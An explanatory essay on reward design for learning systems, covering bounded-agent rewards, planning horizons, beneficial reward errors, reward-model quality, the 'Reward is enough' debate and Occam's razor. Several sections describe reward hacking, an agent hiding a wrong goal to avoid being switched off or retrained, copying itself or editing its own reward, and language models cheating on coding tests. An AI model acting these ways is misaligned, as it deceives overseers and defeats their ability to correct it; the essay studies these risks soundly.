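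In one test, a simulated bird forages on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designers want the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps. The bird plans far ahead, but it can't see a worm until it is standing on it, and its model of the world keeps no record of where it has just looked. With the true reward of 1 per worm, it ate 1.1 worms on average, because it got stuck expecting food where it had found some before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The bird ate 408.7 with the best reward in the search, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place.

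Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared this bird with one that keeps track of which corridors it has checked. With the best reward, the limited bird ate about 65% as many worms as the one that keeps track. They also tested a bird that could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead, when reaching the worm can take eight. Changing the reward helped a great deal when the bird could plan more than zero but fewer than eight steps, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward, and with eight steps, the true reward already worked perfectly.

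A learner can also be limited by how long it has to learn. Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid with two boxes and let food appear in them only during the second half of its 20,000 steps. They scored 54,000 candidate rewards by how much food the agent ate. The best one gave a smaller penalty for opening a box than for other hungry states, so the agent spent the first half learning to reach and open the boxes and could get the food once it appeared.

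A reward tuned to one tiny world can also work in another. Sorg and colleagues tested this with an agent whose simplified model could not represent certain places, in one world because a dark room confused its position sensor and in another because of a strong fan. They penalised the agent for being where its model predicted badly. With the same rounded weights in both worlds, this penalty raised the worms eaten per step from 0.014 to 0.090 in the first and from 0.034 to 0.080 in the second, close to the best achievable rates of 0.090 and 0.083. The same reward worked because the agent had the same weakness in both worlds. The researchers had built these worlds to expose particular weaknesses, but a bonus for height also helped in Acrobot, a standard task of swinging up a two-jointed arm, at all but the coarsest setting of the learner.

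### Planning over a shorter horizon

The foraging reward is more complicated than the true one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied a simpler objective that ignores distant rewards. With a discount factor γ, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps and γ = 0.6 a horizon of 2.5. Designers who care about the long run may still have the agent plan with a lower γ, usually to save computation. Jiang and colleagues found that this can also produce better plans.

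One experiment tested an agent in 1,000 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and judged every policy with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. The agent estimated how each environment worked from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, then computed the best policy for its estimated model using different values of γ. On average, the planning γ whose policies scored best at 0.99 was itself well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased.

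Their explanation is that a short horizon leaves fewer policies to choose from. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the same policy is best however actions lead from state to state, barring ties. As γ approaches 1, at least A^(S−2) policies could be best, depending on where actions lead, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. In these environments that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With so many candidates and so little data, a policy may look best because of errors in the model.

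Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the resulting loss. One term shrinks as the planning horizon approaches the true one, and the other grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. This explains why an intermediate horizon can do better, but the bound is too loose to use for choosing one. For example, if the true γ is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, the first term alone is 90 times the largest reward possible in a single step, and no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward in total.

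The same pattern appeared in a planner that had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate depth worked best, and the best depth grew as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### The pull of mediocre outputs

Language models are limited in another way, because reinforcement learning reinforces what they already do. The usual methods, called policy gradient methods, adjust the network in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how these methods behave when the reward contains mistakes.

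The model gives each output a raw score, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest version of their analysis, changing one output's logit has no direct effect on another's (the outputs have orthonormal features). The logit of an output y then grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward over all outputs. An output that is only slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than an excellent one if the model produces it much more often.

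Suppose there are three possible outputs, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average true reward at the start is 0.41. If the designers wrongly score the mediocre output 0, the average falls to 0.05 and the growth rates change:

| Output | True reward | Initial probability | Logit growth with the true reward | Logit growth with the mediocre output scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
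| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.114 | −0.030 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0.35 | −0.144 | −0.018 |

According to the equations, training on the true reward for 25 units of time gives the mediocre output a probability of about 90% and the best output about 5%. Training on the wrong score for the same time gives the best output a probability of about 90%. Training on the true reward also raises the best output to about 90%, but takes more than 80 units.

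Training on the wrong score does worse at first, though. The average true reward initially rises at a rate of 0.034 when the learner trains on the true reward, but only 0.0005 when it trains on the wrong score. After 10 units the averages are about 0.56 and 0.45, and the wrong score does better only from around 15 units. A designer with a budget of 10 units should therefore use the true reward.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If p is its initial probability, escaping from the mediocre output takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while training with the mediocre output scored at the minimum takes at most on the order of 1/p. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly. For a one-in-a-million output, the ratio is about 3, ignoring constants. The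 true ratio may be larger, since p^(−14/13) is only a lower bound.

### Which errors do harm

Shang and colleagues call scoring the mediocre output 0 a beneficial error, and they call an error benign if it makes almost no difference. One benign error is a wrong score that is still below the average. If the worthless output in the example scored 0.3 by mistake, the average would be 0.515 and training would still push that output down. The exception is a wrong score for the best output, because training could then push down the output the designers most want.

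Errors on very improbable outputs are also benign, but the proof covers only a limited amount of training. With features of length 1 and errors of size 1, the affected outputs need a combined initial probability below about one in a million for the two trained policies to differ by at most 1% after one unit of time. After two units, the limit falls to about 4 in 100 billion. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that a rare way of exploiting the reward will stay rare during long training.

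The most familiar harmful error is to score a bad output above the best one. This leads to reward hacking, where the policy raises the proxy but fails the true objective. A smaller error can also do harm. If the worthless output scored 0.9, the best output would still score highest, but the worthless output's logit would grow at 0.061, compared with 0.014 for the best output, and training would stall with the policy favoring the worthless output.

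How far this applies to real language models depends partly on how outputs are related. If raising the mediocre output's logit lowers the best one's, the policy may never reach the best output. But if the two are similar, learning the mediocre output can help the policy learn the best one, and removing the mediocre output's reward could take away that help.

### Partial credit

Designers of rule-based rewards face a version of this choice when an output meets some requirements but not others. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met. The other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

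When the untrained model met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When it met the two about equally often, either reward tended to work. But in some cases where the starting rates were very unequal, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit and failed to learn them from the all-or-nothing reward.

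The theory fits what happened when Xu and colleagues rewarded a coding agent for the share of tests passed. An empty patch that passes 95 tests out of 100 is a mediocre output that any agent can easily produce, and giving it a reward of 0 removes the incentive to submit it. But their experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

Removing partial credit can stall learning when training relies on a few samples. In the three-output example, if the model makes eight attempts and each has a 5% chance of being the best output, there is a 66% chance that none of them is. If the mediocre output scores 0, the model then learns nothing from that batch, like the coding agent when all its attempts fail. The equations above assume that training uses the exact average over all possible outputs, so even a rare success always contributes. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with sampled attempts,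 but they also cite work on models that almost never succeed at first, where starting with partial credit and switching later to all-or-nothing reward did better than using all-or-nothing reward throughout.

### Accurate reward models that teach badly

A reward can also contain no errors and still make learning slow. In the example, replacing each true reward r with 0.5 + 0.02r gives scores of 0.52, 0.512 and 0.5. This meets the same-ranking standard, since it changes only the unit and the zero point, but every logit now moves fifty times more slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a policy tends to produce, both the proxy and the true reward rise slowly.

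Training with a more accurate reward model can therefore work less well than training with a less accurate one that spreads its scores more widely. In this example, multiplying the scores by 50 fixes the problem. A learned reward model is harder to fix because its scores may differ widely between outputs on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. One that distinguishes good answers from excellent ones but gives all poor answers about the same score could work for a strong policy and be nearly useless for a weak one.

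People usually assess reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred output above the rejected ones. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected output scores below the policy's average, because training will tend to make those outputs less likely anyway. This can be too lenient, because training will also tend to make an excellent preferred output less likely if it scored even lower.

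They tested harm-aware accuracy on four language models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, training each with 13 different reward models. A separate reward model stood in for the true objective. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the resulting improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable outputs, as the theory might suggest, did not consistently help. A designer could not safely choose a reward model by harm-aware accuracy alone.

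### Trading alignment for a stronger signal

A simpler way to train a policy is to collect its attempts, keep the successful ones and teach it to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that with a pass/fail reward the exact version of this method never lowers the success rate. But the improvement can be tiny. If a policy picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating its successes raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

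The gain depends on how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. Russo calls this action-influence and defines it as the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. A proxy definition of success can have more of it than the true reward. At any one decision, the improvement that the proxy brings, divided by the improvement from the true reward, is

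√(Ĩ/I) × correlation

where Ĩ and I are the action-influence under the proxy and the true reward. The correlation is between the advantages of the actions under the two rewards, meaning how far each action is above or below average. If the proxy triples √I and the correlation is 0.5, the policy improves by half as much again. If the correlation is negative, the policy gets worse.

Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines. One has an average payout of 0.9 and rarely strays far from it, while the others average 0.5 but mostly pay close to 0 or close to 1. For simplicity, assume the payouts of those 99 all follow the same Beta distribution, with both parameters equal to 0.5. Picking at random earns 0.504 on average. Imitation based on the true reward, which counts each payout as a success with a probability equal to its size, adds about 0.003. If the designers instead count only payouts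 above 0.8 as successes, the good machine passes 92% of the time and the others about 30%, so imitating the successes adds about 0.008. A threshold of 0.99 is too strict, because it favors machines with occasional very high payouts over the one with the best average. The good machine then passes only 1.5% of the time and the others about 6%, so the average falls by 0.003.

### What the designers still have to know

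In all these cases, the designers needed some access to the true reward to find the helpful distortion. Singh and colleagues could search 54,000 rewards because a simulator counted the food. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) adjust the reward during the agent's life instead of searching beforehand, but they still need the designers' goal to guide the adjustments. Jiang and colleagues show that a designer can choose the planning horizon by testing on held-back data, but that test uses the true discount factor.

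This is a serious restriction, because designers usually turn to a proxy when they can't compute the true objective. To score a mediocre patch 0 on purpose, they need some way to recognise that it is mediocre. They can partly solve this by training with several candidate rewards and having people judge a sample of the results from each, which takes far fewer judgements than scoring every attempt in training. Without any reliable judgements, they can't tell whether an error in the reward helps or harms.

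The benefit also depends on the learner's starting probabilities. If the best output in the example began with probability 0.60 and the mediocre one with 0.05, scoring the mediocre output 0 instead of its true reward would raise the growth rate of the best output's logit only from 0.222 to 0.240. A distortion can also stop helping as the learner improves, as it did for the bird that could plan eight steps ahead. Keeping the distortion might then do harm, since a bird that could find every worm would still get most of its reward for varying its movements.

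These results support choosing a reward that the particular learner can learn from, whether or not it is simple. A shorter horizon simplifies the objective, and an all-or-nothing reward is easier to state than a schedule of partial credit. But the best foraging reward requires a record of when the bird last took each action in each place, and the best reward in the box experiment distinguishes states that the true reward treats alike.

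## Whether a simple reward can produce complex behaviour that people want

The foraging bird needed a complicated reward because it was a weak learner. A strong learner in a rich environment might manage with a very simple one, because it would have to learn everything else in order to work out how to earn the reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this argument. The argument could support the conclusion that a simple reward is enough to make a system very capable, or the different conclusion that it is enough to make the system behave as people want.

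### A simple reward and many abilities

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as ways of maximising a reward. They imagine a squirrel that only tries to minimise its hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them, though it gets no separate reward for memory or deception. In another example, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might begin by learning to recognise pebbles and end up studying the tides, inventing new technology and building a corporation.

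The main evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero learned all of these together and discovered new openings. The same method produced different skills in chess and shogi.

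Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and they accept that one can construct environments where learning fails. Herbert Roitblat objects to the hypothesis, which he calls "so vague as to be almost meaningless" in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He complains that its supporters offer no specific evidence and just keep pointing out that observed behaviour is consistent with it. This complaint is fair about the squirrel, since one can describe almost any successful behaviour after the fact as maximising some reward. It is less fair about AlphaZero, because its designers chose the reward before it developed the skills.

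### Why ability does not settle conduct

Silver and colleagues think many different rewards could lead to similar abilities. A squirrel would need to perceive, move and handle objects whether it maximised its survival time or minimised its pain. But if rewards for collecting pebbles and for improving human welfare would both produce a highly capable agent, the agent's capability is not evidence that it will do what people want.

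AlphaZero can't fill this gap because its reward measured winning, which was its designers' true objective. The pebble collector is a better test. Nothing in its reward limits how it persuades people to help or what it quarries. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) compare the collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

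Silver and Sutton, who also co-wrote the original paper, address this issue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions instead of from human examples and judgements. They concede that pursuing a single reward does not, on its face, give people an AI they can steer towards whatever they want. They propose adapting the reward to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a reward. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user wanted to get fitter, or on exam results if they wanted to learn Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to correct the reward.

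In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the agent maximises measurements such as step count, while the system adjusts the choice of measurements to maximise user feedback. This resembles the search for the best foraging reward, with user feedback in place of the simulator's count of worms. The combined reward is far from simple. Each measurement may be simple, but the network that selects and combines them has no short description. User satisfaction is also itself a proxy. Silver and Sutton expect that people could often correct a bad reward by trial and error, for example by responding to signs of human concern before a paperclip maker had used up the Earth's resources, but they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

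### Fitting everything into one number

Vamplew and colleagues object to the single number. A squirrel or a kitchen robot has to balance several goals, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. They point out that no choice of weights will select certain reasonable compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies, scored for speed and care:

| Policy | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
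| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the balanced policy always scores 4. The reckless policy scores 10w and the timid one scores 10(1 − w). At least one of those two scores is 5 or more, so the balanced policy never scores highest.

This problem affects weighted sums more than single-number rewards in general. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores, given at the end of each delivery, is also a single number, and it selects the balanced policy. Vamplew and colleagues raise a harder case, strict priorities, where no gain in speed can justify a loss of safety. With a penalty of 1,000 points per injury, raising the chance of an injury by one in a million lowers the average reward by only 0.001 points, so the agent would accept the extra risk for any greater gain in speed. A bigger penalty makes such trades rarer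 but can't rule them out. But probably few people want a priority this strict, since people accept small risks whenever they drive to the shops.

Their practical arguments are stronger. An agent that receives only a total of 7 can't tell how much of it came from care, so it has to learn again if its owners decide that care matters more. An agent that keeps separate scores can learn policies for many possible trade-offs and switch between them immediately. It can also explain which trade-off it made, or ask for help with an unfamiliar one. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose AI system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety and damaged products. The system could ask a responsible person or, if it couldn't reach one, shut down safely.

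Separate scores still cover only the goals somebody thought to list. Vamplew and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also acknowledge that their approach might fail to keep a superhuman system manageable, since such a system might deceive the people overseeing it.

### Correcting the reward along the way

Steven Byrnes works on how to align AI systems that learn by reinforcement as brains do. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he accepts that agents of the kind Silver and Sutton describe could become superhuman, but denies that anyone knows how to make them care about people.

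Byrnes starts with the fitness reward, which an agent could raise by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. It could also attach a wearable tracker to a paint shaker to increase the step count, or drug the user to increase hours of sleep. These are cases of reward hacking, and designers deal with milder ones all the time. When an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by driving in circles while on fire, its designers could switch it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this approach to work for a good while. It would stop working once an agent could plan well enough to treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle, because an agent with the wrong goal would then have a reason to hide the problem until nobody could correct it.

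He thinks an adaptable reward doesn't avoid this. Choosing among many possible rewards helps only if at least one of them would lead to a good agent, and he thinks none in the proposal would. User feedback has a similar weakness. People can only punish the lies they notice, so a penalty meant for lying in practice penalizes only getting caught.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that this sort of failure will become common again because designers write reward functions in code, not natural language. Designers could instead have a language model judge the agent's behaviour from written instructions, which would help with crude misreadings like the paint shaker. But the judge would be a learned proxy, and the agent might find ways to fool it.

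Byrnes acknowledges that his argument is much weaker for today's language models. Pretraining on human text gives them human patterns of behaviour, so he counts their apparent kindness as real, if limited, evidence that they are not secretly callous. Human text has already supplied much of the complex behaviour people want, so a simple reward applied to such a model only has to avoid destroying it. In April 2025, Byrnes thought that language models still owed most of their abilities to pretraining, but that callous behaviour was increasing as reinforcement learning contributed more. Silver and Sutton want experience to become the main source of learning, which would weaken the protection that pretraining provides.

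### Are human values too complex for a short reward?

An older argument, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that no short specification could capture what people value. People care about many things that don't reduce to one formula, and leaving out just one could ruin the result. For example, a powerful system that optimised for happiness but not variety might fill the future with endless copies of one pleasant moment. Mathematical work on omitted features supports this worry under certain conditions. Vamplew and colleagues also cite psychological research that identified ten distinct values, including security, benevolence and autonomy, which people in different cultures hold to different degrees.

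Even if values are complex, it doesn't follow that the reward must be. AlphaZero's reward fits on one line, but the trained program uses a large neural network to judge which positions are good. It learned those judgements from the reward and the game, so its designers didn't have to write them down. A simple reward might similarly lead a system to develop complex values that nobody could have specified directly.

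Human development may be an example of a simple reward producing complex behaviour. A newborn has some innate drives, such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people, and grows into an adult with elaborate views about fairness and friendship. If those drives amount to a simple reward function, then such a function can lead to rich social values, at least with a human brain and upbringing.

There are only informal estimates of how short a description of the brain's built-in reward would be. One guess from online discussions is a few tens of hard-wired signals, while Byrnes has suggested dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode. Even the simpler drives have quite intricate biology. For salt alone, Vamplew and colleagues list taste receptors, internal signals from eating and detectors of the concentration of the blood. They also argue against a single objective on the grounds that the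 brain values food more as hunger rises. But a single reward could depend on how hungry the animal is, so this shows only that the reward would not be a fixed weighted sum.

People on both sides can agree that the human reward function is short and still disagree about what follows. Optimists argue that if evolution found a short function that works, many others would probably work too. They think people get most of their values from experience and culture, and that AI developers control a system's experience much more fully than any parent or society controls a child's. On this view, good training data matters more than the exact reward.

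Byrnes thinks the exact innate reward is essential, and that experience of human society is not enough without it. Watching somebody queue for ice cream teaches an observer how to get ice cream, but gives them no reason to care about queuing fairly. In his account, most people also learn that they ought to queue, because they have innate drives to fit in and follow norms. He points to sociopaths, who understand other people's feelings well and can use that knowledge to exploit them. When psychologists try to teach them to care, he says, they mostly learn to fake empathy better.

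He also says that nobody knows how the social part of this reward works. He is trying to find out, and expects the answer to be very different from a function of heart rate and step count, partly because he thinks human social rewards depend on what people think as well as what they do. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets the reward then, without doing anything.

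The human case shows that a short reward for good conduct may exist, but not that an easily written one would work. A short reward can still be hard to find, just as a twenty-digit combination to a safe is hard to guess. Optimists would reply that many different rewards would work. The existence of sociopaths is some evidence against this, because they are human in nearly every other way, but it doesn't show how an artificial learner with different data would turn out. Human conduct is also a modest standard, since people with ordinary social drives do a great deal of harm.

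### The reward and the goal the system learns

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue its reward, although both sides so far have mostly assumed that it does. When a coding agent passes its tests, the reward only reinforces whatever produced that attempt. The agent might learn to pursue high rewards, or it might just acquire the habits that led to them.

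In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues made a related distinction between the objective used to train a system and an objective that the trained system might itself search for ways to achieve. The two could differ. They compared this to evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, but the animals it produces pursue food, sex and company, and humans use contraception.

Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever an agent makes them smile. An agent that wants smiles, one that wants the button pressed and one that just tells jokes to anyone nearby could all earn the same reward in training. They would behave differently if they could press the button themselves. Turner expects training to produce something like a loose collection of habits, each triggered by particular situations. Others reply that training favours compact solutions, and that a general problem-solver with one simple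 goal is more compact than a long list of habits. Critics of this reply doubt that neural networks favour the shortest program, and point out that planning everything from scratch would waste a lot of computation. Nobody has settled the question, and the answer could differ between systems.

This weakens the case against crude rewards and, equally, the case for good ones. An agent trained to collect pebbles may not become a pebble maximiser, so one can't predict a catastrophe just by imagining the most extreme way to earn its reward. But an agent trained with a good reward may not learn to pursue what the designers wanted either. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which they had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The reward correctly measured what the designers wanted. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often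 ran past it to the end of the level, because going right had earned as much in training as going for the coin. A proof that a proxy ranks policies correctly would not help here, since even the true reward gave these two policies the same score in training.

Byrnes describes how a gap between the reward and what a system has learned to value could matter if the system makes plans. The system judges its plans with a learned value function, whose predictions can be wrong for plans unlike any it has tried. Normally, carrying out a bad plan produces a low reward, which corrects the prediction. But if the system plans to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward, the correction comes too late. Byrnes gives the human example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. The drug would give them a high reward, but they reject it because of their learned values,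 and some people who are already addicted take medicines that block the reward. Most of us approve of this, but a programmer who relied on the reward to control an agent that behaved this way would have lost control of it.

A 2025 experiment suggests that rewarding only correct behaviour can also make a language model behave worse. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner used a prompt that encouraged a model to cheat on coding tasks, and discarded every answer that cheated. They then trained the model on the remaining honest answers with the prompt removed, and it cheated more often afterwards. They attribute this to the model's written reasoning, which still dwelt on cheating even when the answer was honest, so training reinforced that way of thinking too. The setup was artificial, and a higher rate of cheating doesn't establish that the model had acquired a goal. In other experiments,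 training on faulty rewards that models could hack has led to wider misbehaviour. In this one, every answer the researchers reinforced was one they wanted, and they discovered the problem only by testing the trained model.

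## Simplicity as protection against overfitting

Scientists have good reason to prefer simple models, because a model with too much freedom overfits, meaning that it fits the noise in its data and then predicts new cases badly. The same reasoning supports simple objectives when designers fit the reward to data, as they often do. It gives little support to simple objectives that designers write in advance, and it doesn't cover what happens once a policy trains on the reward.

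### How extra freedom makes predictions worse

Suppose designers want to predict how people will rate a chatbot's answers out of ten. Short answers have a true average rating of 6 and long answers 7, and individual ratings scatter around those averages with a variance of 4. The designers have n ratings of short answers and n of long ones. They can predict ratings using a single average for all answers or a separate average for each length.

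The single average would be wrong even with unlimited data, because it would converge to 6.5, half a point off for both kinds. This error is the bias, and it adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the expected squared error. The rest of the expected squared error is the variance of the estimate, which comes from random sampling and equals 4 divided by the number of ratings used. The single average uses all 2n ratings, so its variance is 2/n. A separate average for each kind has no bias but uses only n ratings, so its variance is 4/n.

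| Ratings of each kind | Expected squared error, single average | Expected squared error, separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

With fewer than eight ratings of each kind, the designers will predict better if they ignore a real difference. They can't tell this from how well each option fits their sample, because separate averages always fit the sample at least as well as a single average. The short planning horizons that Jiang and colleagues studied helped for a similar reason, since they left fewer policies that could look best by chance.

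### Akaike's criterion

In the early 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to discount a model's fit for its freedom. His criterion is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the highest likelihood the model can give the data. Lower is better. If the designers know the variance of the ratings, the single average has one parameter and the separate averages have two, so the separate averages have to lower −2 ln L by more than 2 to win. They lower it by nd²/8, where d is the gap between the two averages in the sample. With 4 ratings of each kind, AIC therefore chooses separate averages only if the gap is more than 2 points. With 20 ratings, 0.9 points is enough. The expected reduction is n/8 + 1, which is more than 2 exactly when n is more than 8, the point at which separate averages start to predict better.

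The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that this explains why scientists are right to care about simplicity. In their view, AIC estimates how accurately a family of curves, once fitted, will predict new data from the same source. A simple family can score better than a complex one even if everyone knows it is false, so scientists can prefer it without relying on taste or believing that nature is simple. This preference weakens with more data, because the differences in ln L grow while the penalty stays the same.

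However, the number of parameters is a crude measure of a model's freedom to fit data. The curve sin(αx) has only one parameter, but choosing a large enough α can make it match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably spaced points.

### An argument that does not assume a simple world

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), offers a justification that uses a better measure of freedom, the VC dimension of the class of rules that a learner may choose from. This is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three points in a plane into any two groups, as long as the points are not in a row, but there is no set of four points for which they can do this, so their VC dimension is 3. The sine curves have an infinite VC dimension.

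A central theorem of learning theory says that error on the sample is a reliable guide to error on new cases, whatever the distribution of cases, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to

(V − ln δ)/ε²

where V is the VC dimension, ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two error rates and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger one. The argument then has two premises. Learners should want this guarantee, and they can have it, or have a stronger version of it, only by choosing from a simpler class. So they should keep the class as simple as their knowledge of the problem allows. Nothing here assumes that the true rule is simple.

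The theorem guarantees only a rule close to the best in the class, so knowledge of the problem is essential for choosing a class that contains a good rule. A class with a single rule has a VC dimension of 0 and a very strong guarantee, but that rule may be terrible.

Often nobody knows enough to choose a small class in advance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel with the same main title, extends the argument to a sequence of ever larger classes, where the learner adds a penalty for the size of the class to the error on the sample. The penalty helps much more when a simple class turns out to be good than it hurts when none does. For example, the paper's formulas can be applied at 95% confidence to 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the error margin is about 44% narrower than if the learner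 had treated all 100 as one class. If the best rule is only in the last class, the margin is about 2% wider. Sterkenburg concedes that he has not proved that only such penalties can provide these guarantees, and that testing candidates on held-back data might do as well.

In both papers, simplicity is a property of the class of rules, not of any individual rule. A class that contains only one rule is as simple as a class can be, even if that rule is a thousand lines long. Designers who write a reward before seeing any data cannot have overfitted it, so making it shorter gives no extra protection. For example, cutting a coding agent's test suite from a thousand tests to ten would not make the reward any safer in this respect. The argument for simplicity does apply if the designers try many rewards and keep the best, as Singh and colleagues did with their 54,000 candidates, because the best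 one may have scored well by luck.

### Why choose only one hypothesis?

Occam's razor is the traditional advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, find this advice vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also criticise the economist Milton Friedman, who told scientists to use partly arbitrary criteria, such as simplicity, to choose among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, but never explained why they should choose just one when they could report what each plausible hypothesis predicts.

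This objection doesn't refute Sterkenburg's argument, which Dominitz and Manski cite as one that does not assume the truth is simple. Sterkenburg gives a reason to restrict the options before seeing the data, not a reason to believe the simplest option that fits the data. But the objection matters for rewards. Suppose that in every pair of answers people have judged, the better answer was both longer and more accurate. A reward for length and a reward for accuracy then fit the judgements equally well, and length is much simpler to compute. Choosing length because it is simpler would be a serious mistake. The designers could instead keep both rewards and look for a policy that does acceptably on each, for example by using the lower of the two scores as the reward.

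### Networks that fit everything and still generalise

Modern neural networks complicate the argument further. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, but the same networks predicted new images well when trained on the real labels. VC dimension gives no useful guarantee for a class of models that can fit any labels on its training set. Researchers have observed double descent, where error on new cases rises as networks approach the size at which they can barely fit the training data, then falls again as they grow larger.

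One proposed explanation is that training tends to find smooth functions among the many that fit the training data perfectly. That would still be a preference for simplicity, but a parameter count doesn't measure it. Sterkenburg leaves open what this means for Occam's razor. For now, designers can't assume that a small reward model will predict new judgements better than one with billions of parameters.

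### Equal weights against fitted weights

Psychology provides direct evidence favoring a simple score over an elaborate one. In 1979 Robyn Dawes compared ways of weighting several variables to predict an outcome. Regression uses the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes's alternative puts the variables on a common scale and adds them with equal weights, so people decide only which variables to include and whether each raises or lowers the prediction. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of his examples.

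| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, original cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients' diagnosis (neurosis or psychosis) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The data on grades covered only 90 students and ten variables, and the fitted weights did much worse on new cases than on the ones they came from. This overfitting was enough to put equal weights ahead. The data on diagnosis covered 861 patients, and the fitted weights did almost as well on new cases as on the original ones and clearly beat equal weights.

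Wrong weights often do little harm because useful predictors tend to be positively correlated. Suppose the correct score is 2x + y and a designer uses x + y. If x and y have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the two scores have a correlation of 0.98. If x and y have a correlation of −0.9, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.57.

Training can make the choice of weights matter more. Accuracy and clarity may go together among a base policy's answers, in which case equal weights rank those answers well. But a policy trained on the sum of the two may then produce answers that gain a lot of one at the expense of the other, and the ranking of these answers depends much more on the weights. Dawes's results support equal weights for ranking applicants or patients like those in the data, but they don't show that equal weights would work as a training reward.

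### Choosing a loss by the noise in the data

Some objectives encode a claim about data, and evidence can test that claim. If a model's errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ², minus the logarithm of the likelihood of an observation y, given the prediction ŷ, is

(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) + a constant

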